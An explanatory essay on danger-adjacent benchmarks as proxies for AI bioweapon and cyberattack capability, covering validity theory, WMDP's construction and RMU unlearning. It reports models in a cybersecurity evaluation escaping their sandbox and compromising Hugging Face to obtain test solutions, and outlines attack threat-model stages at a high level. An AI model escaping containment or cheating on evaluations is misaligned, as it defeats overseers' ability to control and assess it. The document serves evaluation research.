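# Danger-Adjacent Benchmarks as Proxies for Dangerous AI Capabilities: Their Validity and Safe Ways to Test It

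## What danger-adjacent benchmarks are and why they are used

A danger-adjacent benchmark, also called a proxy, tests skills close to a dangerous ability but is safe enough to run and share widely. Companies, government institutes and academic researchers give these tests to AI models, mostly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. The model answers more or less harmless questions, and evaluators use its score to infer how well it would do on a dangerous task they never gave it.

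Companies act on such inferences. In 2025, several released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific assessment.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025, is a danger-adjacent benchmark made up of practical laboratory problems. A typical question describes a virus procedure that has gone wrong, often with an image, and asks how to fix it. Virologists wrote the questions, basing many on problems in their own experiments, and tried to choose ones that a web search would not solve. The test serves as a proxy for whether a model could help someone without a virologist's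 training get hold of a dangerous pathogen, grow it and turn it into a weapon. A proxy is needed because no one can responsibly set a model that project and grade the result.

In AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott call the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) a "reasonable proxy" for useful virological ability, which would help an attacker as well as an honest researcher. Hendrycks is at the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the test, so this is partly a developer's view of its own work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, is more cautious. Because the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, the report treats the score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The two readings are compatible, and the gap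 between them depends on how much of a misuse project consists of troubleshooting, which a virology test can't determine.

### Target, proxy and uplift

The *target capability* is the dangerous ability that evaluators want to know about, here the ability to enable a novice to produce a pathogen. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno's guide for the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. The definition specifies a novice because different people face different constraints. A model that explains a technique adds little for a trained virologist with a laboratory, and it may also add little for a novice who has no materials.

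Many researchers in the field talk about *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with AI help than with the internet or other tools alone. A model can answer many virology questions correctly and still give no uplift if people can easily find the same information through a web search.

A *hazardous evaluation* tests the target capability itself, or something so close to it that the contents have to stay private. A good set of questions and answers about weapons would be useful to people who want weapons. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave this reason in *The WMDP Benchmark* for instead building the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a large public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Running a hazardous evaluation can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated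 test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. The CSIS guide concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real settings and, given such containment failures, should not try to.

A model's score on any test, safe or hazardous, also depends on *elicitation*, the work of getting the model to perform its best through prompts, tools or further training. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have elicited it. Igor Ivanov describes a likely case in *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals* (2025), a shared document that Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research compiled from contributions by people in the field. When the US AI Safety Institute tested OpenAI's model o1 on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, it gave o1 a tool for running code but no genetic databases or search engine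 for scientific papers. Ivanov thinks the institute therefore underestimated what the model could do.

### How evaluators test

The cheapest format is the question set, usually multiple choice. One example is ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), its question writers changed or deleted individual steps in published laboratory protocols, and the model has to identify the correction that would fix the procedure. The format is popular because a computer does the grading, so anyone can repeat the test and compare models. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that such benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They doubt that ProtocolQA is a good measure of danger,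 because an attacker could look up the correct protocol and it's unclear whether the planted errors resemble the ones people make.

An agent task gives the model tools and a goal, and the model works through many steps by itself. Cybench, for example, is a collection of security exercises in which the model must break into practice systems, much as human hackers do in "capture the flag" contests. Agent tasks are closer to real work than quizzes are, but they usually cost more to run.

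Other formats involve human participants. In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and probe a model interactively for harmful abilities and weak safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described another format, the controlled study, in a taxonomy of biological evaluations. Researchers usually assign participants at random to work with an AI model or with existing resources such as internet search, and compare how far each group gets. This is the format that measures uplift directly. Participants may work entirely on a computer, for instance by writing out a plan, or handle cells and liquids themselves in a wet lab.

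The choice among these matters a good deal. The CSIS guide compares two results. In one study, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a wet-lab trial with 153 participants, AI help made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage task. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the contrast is a reason not to treat writing a plan as equivalent to carrying it out.

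### Precursor, neighbour or component

WMDP uses harmless questions to estimate harmful abilities. Li and colleagues sort biological and computer knowledge into three hazard levels: green, such as the textbook fact that mitochondria power the cell; yellow, which includes expert-level virology; and red, such as a recipe for smallpox. WMDP's questions come from the yellow level, and each is supposed to test a precursor, neighbour or component of red knowledge.

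Suppose an examiner has to judge whether a pianist can play a particular concerto, but is not allowed to hear it.

Some danger-adjacent benchmarks test *precursors*, which are skills learned on the way to a dangerous capability, as a pianist learns scales and sight-reading on the way to a concerto. Li and colleagues give the example of research on enhancing known pathogens, which they treat as a precursor to developing new viruses. Failure on a precursor is much more informative than success, because someone who cannot play a scale will not get through a concerto, but many people who can play scales couldn't either.

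A benchmark can also test a *neighbour* of the dangerous capability, meaning a different capability of similar difficulty. In chemistry, for example, questions on a single topic such as synthesis range from harmless to sensitive, and "The WMDP Benchmark" uses questions near the limit of what could be published. The target capability doesn't strictly depend on its neighbour. Evaluators hope that a model that has learned one has probably learned the other, but it may have learned only one of them. If a developer removed a narrow set of dangerous facts from a model's training data, the model might do well on the neighbouring questions and still lack the target knowledge.

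A *component* is a part of the dangerous capability itself. For example, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of spreading, and evaluators can test knowledge of each separately. Such tests don't show whether a model can put the parts together. Li and colleagues concede that a model with a high score on WMDP may still lack the reasoning ability to combine its knowledge into the steps a weapon requires, whereas a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge to be of much help. But a low-scoring model might still help a user who already has the missing component or can find it elsewhere.

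The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a summary for general readers, describes the three relations slightly differently. It says the proxy information "correlates with" hazardous knowledge, neighbours it or is a component of it. This wording obscures a difference between correlation and the other two relations. Correlation is the result that any such relation should produce if the proxy works, and experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

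Proxies of this kind also exist outside biology and cybersecurity. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about work with a team at Anthropic, Duvenaud (2024) mentions a Google DeepMind task in which a model tries to persuade a person to give $20 to charity. The task is presumably a proxy for persuading people to do something terrible. Duvenaud wanted to show that, under a wide variety of conditions, a model would not be dangerous, which he called "a really hard claim to support".

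### Private tests and public tests

A more realistic test that is kept secret would shrink the gap, but outsiders could not check it. Ho and Berg had this problem with Anthropic's trial of how much its model Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic set its danger thresholds as multiples of the score people achieved with the internet alone, which was 25%. A fivefold threshold would be 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%, but Anthropic had published neither the marking scheme nor the scale's range. Some of this secrecy surely protects sensitive details, but the top mark on a scale seems unlikely to be one of them. Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result means extra work and delay.

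Li and colleagues made a different objection, that private tests tend to cover a few specific routes to harm. A model can fail all of these tests and still be useful for a route that no test covers.

Public tests let other researchers check the questions and rerun the scores, but developers must remove anything that would help an attacker, which is often the material closest to the dangerous capability being measured. Expert reviewers kept the most hazardous questions out of the public version of WMDP. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats that could not be released until after an information-hazard review, which checks for harm that true information could cause if it spread. Public tests also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. According to Ho and Berg, models had come close to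 the maximum on most public biology benchmarks by June 2025, with the VCT as the main exception, but what this meant for the risk was uncertain. They regarded poor results as a good sign that a model added little danger, but good results as "highly ambiguous".

Developers can publish part of a private test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that they publish their general methods, main findings and results on public benchmarks. It recommends sharing detailed interpretations of proxy evaluations, which explain what the scores imply about harmful outcomes, only with trusted networks of experts and officials. The reason is that these interpretations would have to name the steps where an attacker is likely to get stuck. As a result, the public sees the scores without the argument that connects them to the danger.

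### The connection as a research problem

In 2025, people who build and fund these tests said openly that the connection was weak. Jasper Götting, who was lead author on the VCT paper, and Seth Donoughe wrote an entry on biology for *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*. They wrote that it is "mostly unknown" how far benchmark results predict success in a real wet lab, and that the preliminary studies had been small and largely exploratory. One difficulty is that a biological problem often has several solutions. Another is that advances in laboratory automation could change how much a person's manual skill matters. They proposed measuring AI uplift on different laboratory methods for complete novices, people with some technical background, students and working scientists.

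Hobbhahn's own entry in the same document explains that evaluators would like to use quick, simple tests to decide when to run slow, rigorous ones. For example, a simple set of biology questions could determine whether a model needs an extensive agent evaluation. He asks for experiments on whether question-answering scores predict performance on agent tasks, whether automated tests predict the results of tests that require humans, and whether either kind of automated test predicts uplift, the improvement in what people can do with a model's help. The pairs he suggests, from mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, each match an easier automated benchmark with a harder one, so none of them would measure uplift. His estimate of one to four weeks' work seems fair for these comparisons, but the biology entry, which requires people to do laboratory work, is estimated to take at least several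 months.

In a call for research proposals early in 2025, drafted by Catherine Brewer with Alex Lawsen, the funder Open Philanthropy argued that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that others expected them to play. "If-then commitments" already depended on these evaluations. Under such commitments, developers agree to take specific steps, such as pausing training until better safeguards are in place, once a model crosses a capability threshold. Open Philanthropy considered existing benchmarks inadequate for *ruling in* a serious risk (giving compelling evidence that a dangerous capability is present), as opposed to *ruling out* the risk when a model does badly. It also considered the science of how capabilities relate to one another underdeveloped, and it expected outside evaluators, who already had trouble getting access to models, to have more trouble as security tightened.

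Some of this was self-criticism, since Cybench and LAB-Bench had come out of Open Philanthropy's previous funding round. In its new call, the funder noted that Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic cyber capability but doesn't test whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown software flaws. For the next round, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million, it preferred tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of general precursors. It favored tests of offensive security over tests of coding, and tests of the hardest steps of an attack over tests of offensive security in general. It also wanted research on when cheap evaluations can predict the results of costly ones. There is some tension between the two requests, because tests of the hardest steps in an attack are also the least safe to publish. If evaluators follow the funder's preference, more of the important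 tests will be private, and outsiders will depend more on knowing what the cheap public ones predict.

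## What it means for a proxy to be valid

In psychology and educational testing, *validity* means how well a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) argues that people can validate only a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not the test itself.

Suppose a model does well on the Virology Capabilities Test. One evaluator might conclude that it knows more about fixing failed virus experiments than last year's model did, another that it needs a full round of private testing, and a third that it could help a novice produce a pathogen. The third conclusion needs far more evidence than the first. This follows Kane's general rule that ambitious claims are more useful than modest ones but harder to support. Kane adds that evidence for an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a use of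 that score. Even if everyone agreed that the test measures virology troubleshooting, a company that released a model because of a low score would still have to defend that decision, including what happens if it is wrong.

On a rival view, validity belongs to the instrument. A thermometer is valid because temperature changes its reading, however people use that reading. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats the two views as complementary, but follows Kane in asking what a benchmark can justify. It writes the problem as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and assumptions A together imply an inference I. If the test questions are new to the model, drawn at random from one source and numerous enough, a score shows roughly how the model would do on more questions of the same kind. Anyone who draws a broader conclusion has to state the further assumptions it needs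 and support them with evidence, and should narrow the conclusion where that evidence is weak. Nearly all of the difficulty with a danger-adjacent benchmark is in the assumptions.

### The kinds of validity

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* covers public biology tests and private tests of dual-use skills and of workflows that lead directly to harmful agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. The developer still lists construct validity as a limitation, because the tests cover only knowledge and experimental design, and real misuse could draw on other capabilities. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how people evaluate AI agents, treats this kind of gap as a matter of *content validity*, meaning whether a test covers the whole ability or only the part that is easy to measure.

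*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a score predicts a separately measured outcome. For biology, the obvious outcome is success in a laboratory, but Götting and Donoughe noted that how well benchmarks predict this is mostly unknown. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, mentions that in SPIKE-Bench, a test involving protein sequences written by language models, a model's tendency to refuse requests poorly predicted how risky its sequences were.

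*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) adds two further kinds of validity. A test has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other tests of the same ability, preferably ones that use a different method. It has *discriminant validity* if it agrees less with tests of different abilities. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so the test did not measure a separate social intelligence.

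Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found some convergence between two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests. One gives a model harmful tasks to carry out as an agent, and the other uses prompts designed to get around its safeguards. After adjustment for general knowledge, the two tests' scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the tests measure something in common, but not that either measures safety in general.

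Discriminant validity is harder to achieve. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings from "knowledge" benchmarks matched those from "reasoning" benchmarks about as closely as they matched those from other "knowledge" benchmarks. Because general capability raises most scores together, a danger-adjacent benchmark meant to test weapons-related biology might rank models just as a mathematics test would.

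Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively. Campbell and Fiske warned in 1959 that every test score depends on both the ability being tested and the method of measuring it. So if a proxy and a hazardous evaluation are both multiple-choice quizzes, some of the correlation between them may come from the format. Agreement between a quiz and a laboratory trial would be much better evidence that the proxy is valid.

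*External validity* is the degree to which a finding holds outside the models, people and conditions of the study. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial in which participants planned the reconstruction of a single virus. Those who used a rival model, Kimi K3, scored 6.6 on average, and those who used Beam scored 0.4. The developer warns that the result may not generalize to other biological threats, but also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, citing the small sample and a significant outlier. That conclusion seems too strong to me even for this one virus, because a small sample with an outlier is weak evidence.

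### From a score to a risk

An argument that runs from a proxy score to a claim about danger needs at least five premises:

1. The score reflects the skill that the test is named for.
2. The dangerous task requires that skill.
3. The skill, together with what the attacker already has, is enough for the task.
4. These relations also hold for new models, better elicitation and other attackers.
5. Having the capability changes the odds of harm.

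Each of them can fail.

A score can reflect something other than the named skill. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model must find a flaw in some code and use it to extract hidden information. If the flaw appeared in the training data, the model may write the attack from memory, and the test measures how well it exploits known flaws rather than whether it can discover new ones. If the model has internet access, it can look the flaw up. Removing that access fixes the problem but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers are online. Models can also cheat. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to obtain test solutions.

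Sometimes the scoring rule is at fault. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision P (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall R (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

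The dangerous task may not require the skill that the proxy tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failure on the proxy shows very little if there is another way to do the task that the evaluators didn't think of. They think evaluators with enough expertise about attackers might be able to rule out such alternatives when the danger is human misuse. They are more pessimistic about AI systems that act by themselves, which may find routes that no human would take. Gekker and colleagues give the example of an attack on a power company. An outsider has to research the target first, but an employee already knows the network. A model that fails a test of reconnaissance could still help the employee. For failure on the proxy to be reassuring, the attack must require the skill and the attacker must need the model to supply it.

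A proxy can also fail in the opposite way, by measuring a skill that the task requires but that isn't enough to complete it. CSIS describes harm as becoming feasible once an attacker has enough resources. A state program already has most of what it needs, including money, materials, laboratories and staff, while a novice has very little, so the same help from a model could make harm feasible for the state program but not for the novice. This may partly explain why AI help improved people's written virus protocols in one study but made no significant difference to laboratory work in another. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which sets biology tasks for AI agents, recommends tests that match the individual steps of a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing all of them. This is clearly better than testing one step, but, as with WMDP's components, a model that passes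 every test may still be unable to combine the steps.

A relation that holds among the models in a study may also disappear in a larger group. Wang and colleagues at first found what looked like a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. This is a serious problem for comparisons between proxies and harder tests, many of which involve only a handful of models.

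Attackers may also have better data than evaluators. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that a government might train a model further on a private database of software flaws and get better results than evaluators could with public data. They suggest setting thresholds low enough to leave a margin for this. However, a margin helps only if capabilities grow gradually. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet show that a warning skill will appear well before the dangerous one, so both might arrive in the same model.

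Finally, a capability can be real and make little difference to harm. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that writes working malicious code that most basic security software would catch. The code would probably do no damage on a well-monitored network, so they propose a threshold that requires it to go undetected. Similarly, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm to users. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku had similar refusal rates for test requests about self-harm (about 98%) and hateful or toxic ones (95%), but hateful requests are almost three times as common in real conversations. Multiplying the share of requests the model does not refuse by how often people make them gives about 1 answered request in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. Nobody has comparable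 data on how often people attempt to make biological weapons, so for the most serious risks this last premise depends mostly on expert judgment.

### Ruling out and ruling in

An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability infers from a low score that the model lacks a skill the dangerous task requires, and so can't do the task. The skill must be necessary for the task, but it doesn't have to be sufficient, because the evaluator isn't claiming that a model with the skill could do the task. The main threat to the measurement is poor elicitation, which makes a capable model look incapable.

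Ruling in a dangerous capability means inferring it from a high score, which requires that the skill the proxy measures be sufficient for that capability. Memorized answers and cheating are the main threats to the measurement because they make an incapable model look capable. To make a claim about risk, the evaluator also has to argue that the capability changes the odds of harm.

Goemans and colleagues give a detailed rule-out argument for cyberattacks in the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Their attacker is a technical person with no security expertise who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer chooses hacking exercises that resemble the steps of such an attack and measures how people at different skill levels do on them. If the model cannot bring the non-expert up to the level of a cybersecurity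 apprentice, and the evaluators elicited its abilities properly, the developer concludes that this kind of attack is not a concern. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, assuming that a model unable to enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a developer under commercial pressure may choose exercises that the model does badly on, and that volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers. They also suggest attaching a probability to each claim instead of treating it as true. If a developer is 90% confident in each of four necessary claims, and the doubts are independent, the whole argument deserves only about 66% confidence. Barnett and Thiergart would go further and have regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

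Rule-out arguments are still the easier of the two. The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a "weird one-directionality" in existing tests, the same asymmetry that Ho and Berg saw between poor and good results. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends such tests because they are cheaper and easier to repeat than laboratory studies, improve on arguing from first principles, and can help rule capabilities out. This defense is reasonable, but it gets weaker as scores approach the maximum, because a test that every new model passes can't rule anything out.

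A passing score can justify precautions even when it is weak evidence of a dangerous capability. Ho and Berg thought it plausible that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but did not think existing biology evaluations provided strong evidence of this. They still considered Anthropic largely justified in activating stricter safeguards. In Kane's terms, the evidence was too weak for the ambitious interpretation but good enough for a cautious use.

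### Why a good average can be a bad safety test

In an invented set of 40 models, 10 have the target capability. An evaluator runs a proxy on all of them and then learns, by some other means, which ones have the capability. The proxy flags 18 models, and 9 of those have it. It clears the other 22, and one of those has it too.

The proxy's *sensitivity*, the share of dangerous models that it catches, is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Half of its flags are false alarms. Overall, it classifies 30 of the 40 models correctly, or 75%, which is no better than clearing every model.

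Now suppose that a second proxy flags only 6 models, all of them dangerous.

| | First proxy | Second proxy | Clearing every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models flagged | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| False alarms | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous models among those cleared | 1 of 22 | 4 of 34 | 10 of 40 |
| Correct verdicts | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| Correlation with the truth | 0.52 | 0.73 | undefined |

The second proxy is more accurate and correlates better with the target capability, but it clears four dangerous models, while the first clears one. If a flag means a few more weeks of testing and a miss means releasing a model that can help someone start an epidemic, the first proxy is a much better safety test. A paper that reported only accuracy and correlation would recommend the second, because those measures don't account for how much worse a miss is than a false flag.

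Which model a proxy misses also matters. The first proxy's one miss might be a model that hardly anyone uses, or it might be one that its developer has released for anyone to download and modify, and that nobody can now withdraw.

How reassuring it is when the first proxy clears a model also depends on how common the capability is. The proxy catches 90% of the dangerous models and clears 21 of the 30 safe ones, or 70%. Suppose these rates stay the same while models improve until 30 of the 40 have the target capability. The proxy then misses 3 of the 30 dangerous models and clears 7 of the 10 safe ones, so 3 of the 10 models it clears are dangerous. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous has risen from under 5% to 30%.

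Even the 90% sensitivity is uncertain, because it is estimated from only 10 dangerous models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. That calculation also treats the models as independent, which they usually aren't, because developers release families of models with similar training. An evaluator who wants to use a proxy to rule out danger would need to check it against many more dangerous models, and there have not been many.

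### How often benchmarks meet these standards

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a large review of how benchmark makers treat validity. It covers 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each article defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

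About 78% of the articles defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most cases a reader can't tell whether one model really did better than another. Just over half (53.4%) presented some evidence of construct validity, and that figure is generous because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, the comparison that matters most for a proxy.

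Many benchmark makers (27.0%) also relied at least partly on existing data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues use the AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, to show how this can mislead. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how the model handles larger numbers. A danger-adjacent benchmark has a similar problem, since its makers select questions partly for being safe to publish.

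Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that the makers had specified in advance, with fixed triggers such as a standard list of harmful prompts. This matters for necessity, because a benchmark with a fixed list can't detect a route to harm that its makers didn't think of. In 68% of the benchmarks, the model gave a single response to a single prompt, though a real attacker can ask follow-up questions for weeks.

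The link from scores to harm was even weaker. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of binary outcomes, such as pass or fail, so a trivial failure counts the same as a catastrophic one. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. 38% explicitly based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Yu and colleagues call the usual result a "proxy-of-a-proxy", because the makers turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts, then turn the model's responses into a number.

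These figures apply only loosely to danger-adjacent benchmarks. Bean and colleagues left out tests that companies publish outside the main conferences, and two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately. Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative trends, and many of the benchmarks they examined measure behavior, such as bias or refusals, rather than capability. People who write virology tests may be more careful than average, since they have thought hard about what an attacker would need. But they can't check their proxies against real misuse the way a coding test's designer can check it against real programming work.

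## Harmless questions as a measure of hazardous knowledge

Developers can check a danger-adjacent benchmark against questions too hazardous to publish. Li and colleagues did this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), withholding some biology questions that expert reviewers considered too sensitive. When they trained models to lose the knowledge behind the public questions, scores on the private questions fell too. This is good evidence that the two sets are linked, though it's less clear how.

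### From threat models to questions

Li and colleagues began with threat models, which describe how an attacker might proceed and where a language model might help. In biology, the attacker forms a plan, repeatedly designs, builds and tests an agent while learning from the results, and finally releases it. They matched areas of published biology to these steps, with past bioweapons programs and research on enhanced pathogens for planning, methods for reconstructing viruses for building, and laboratory assays for testing and learning. For release, they included only questions about historical attacks because they judged anything further too sensitive. The public test therefore covers little of one of the most dangerous steps.

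The cybersecurity threat model has four stages: gathering information about a target, finding a flaw and building a tool to exploit it, using the tool, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. Li and colleagues concentrated on the second stage because it often takes the most skill and much less skilled attackers can use an exploit once someone has packaged it. About 1,240 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions cover this stage and only 20 cover information gathering, so a model could get all 20 wrong and lose only one percentage point. In chemistry, the steps are buying materials, then making, purifying, transporting and deploying a weapon.

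Academics and technical consultants then wrote four-choice questions that an attacker might face at each step. They favored offensive knowledge because the benchmark was also meant to guide the removal of knowledge from models, and removing defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, would make a model less useful to honest people.

At least two experts from different organizations checked each question for quality. The team dropped every question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists judged each question in those fields. Finally, the team took legal advice on whether publication would comply with US export controls. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to Li and colleagues, and the final version has 3,668: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The set cost more than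 $200,000 to develop.

The specialists flagged questions according to their own ideas of risk, so the line between public and private questions depends on their judgment. Some private questions may be only slightly more hazardous than the public ones.

### Making a model lose the public knowledge

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Li and colleagues developed an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

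A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns a token into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which the next layer uses. RMU trains the model on two kinds of text. When the text is about a hazardous topic, RMU pushes the activations at one chosen layer toward a random direction and makes them much larger, so that later layers have trouble using them. When the text is ordinary, RMU keeps the activations close to what they were. The training minimizes this quantity:

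total loss = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over ordinary text

Here M(t) is the changing model's activations for token t, and M₀(t) is the original model's. The vector u is a random unit vector, c sets the size of the disrupted activations, and α sets the weight given to preserving ordinary text. Li and colleagues needed to change only three layers.

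RMU trains on hazardous and ordinary text, not on the benchmark's questions. For biology, the hazardous text was the research papers that the writers had used to create the public questions. For cybersecurity, it was passages from GitHub that a language model had rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive content. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia.

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three openly available models and tested them before and after. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. All scores below are percentages, and guessing gives 25%.

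| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
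| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, the best of the three on biology, reduced the biology score only to 43.8% and also lowered the MMLU score by about seven points.

The private set contained 122 biology questions. Li and colleagues give the scores on it only in a chart and describe them as similar to the scores on the public biology questions. If so, Zephyr-7B fell from about 64% on the hazardous questions to about 31%. With 122 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. That fall is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the set is too small to show whether hazardous knowledge survived slightly better than harmless knowledge.

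### Why an intervention is better evidence than a correlation

If the public and private scores rose together across 30 models, general capability alone could explain the correlation. Scores on a history exam might also correlate with the private scores.

The RMU experiment compares a model with a copy of itself altered by RMU. They have the same size and original training, and their overall MMLU scores differ by one or two points. Chemistry serves as a control because Li and colleagues didn't try to remove it, and chemistry scores fell by about three points at most. The fall in the private scores therefore can't be due to a general loss of ability, or to the models forgetting how to take multiple-choice tests. Something that RMU did to the models' handling of the public biology also affected their handling of the hazardous biology.

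But damage to the whole topic would produce the same result. If someone tears the virology pages out of an encyclopedia, the dangerous entries disappear along with the harmless ones because they were next to each other. That doesn't show that a reader who knows the harmless entries also knows the dangerous ones.

The table suggests that RMU caused this kind of damage. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, yet two of the three models fell to about chance on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU unlearns too much, and their choice of ordinary text helps explain why. They had collected harmless biology papers to help preserve nearby knowledge, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia text, so the training did not indicate which parts of virology to keep. Removing whole topics was also part of the plan. The Center for AI Safety's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*,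 a newsletter from the time of the first release, explains that collecting the hazardous information itself would have been risky because someone could leak or steal it.

The first version of the method, CUT, steered the model's activations in a "novice-like" direction, and the newsletter describes it as retraining models to behave like novices. Li and colleagues later found that a random direction worked just as well, because the effect came from making the activations larger. Unlike a novice, who only lacks certain facts, a model with oversized activations may be unable to process text on the subject at all.

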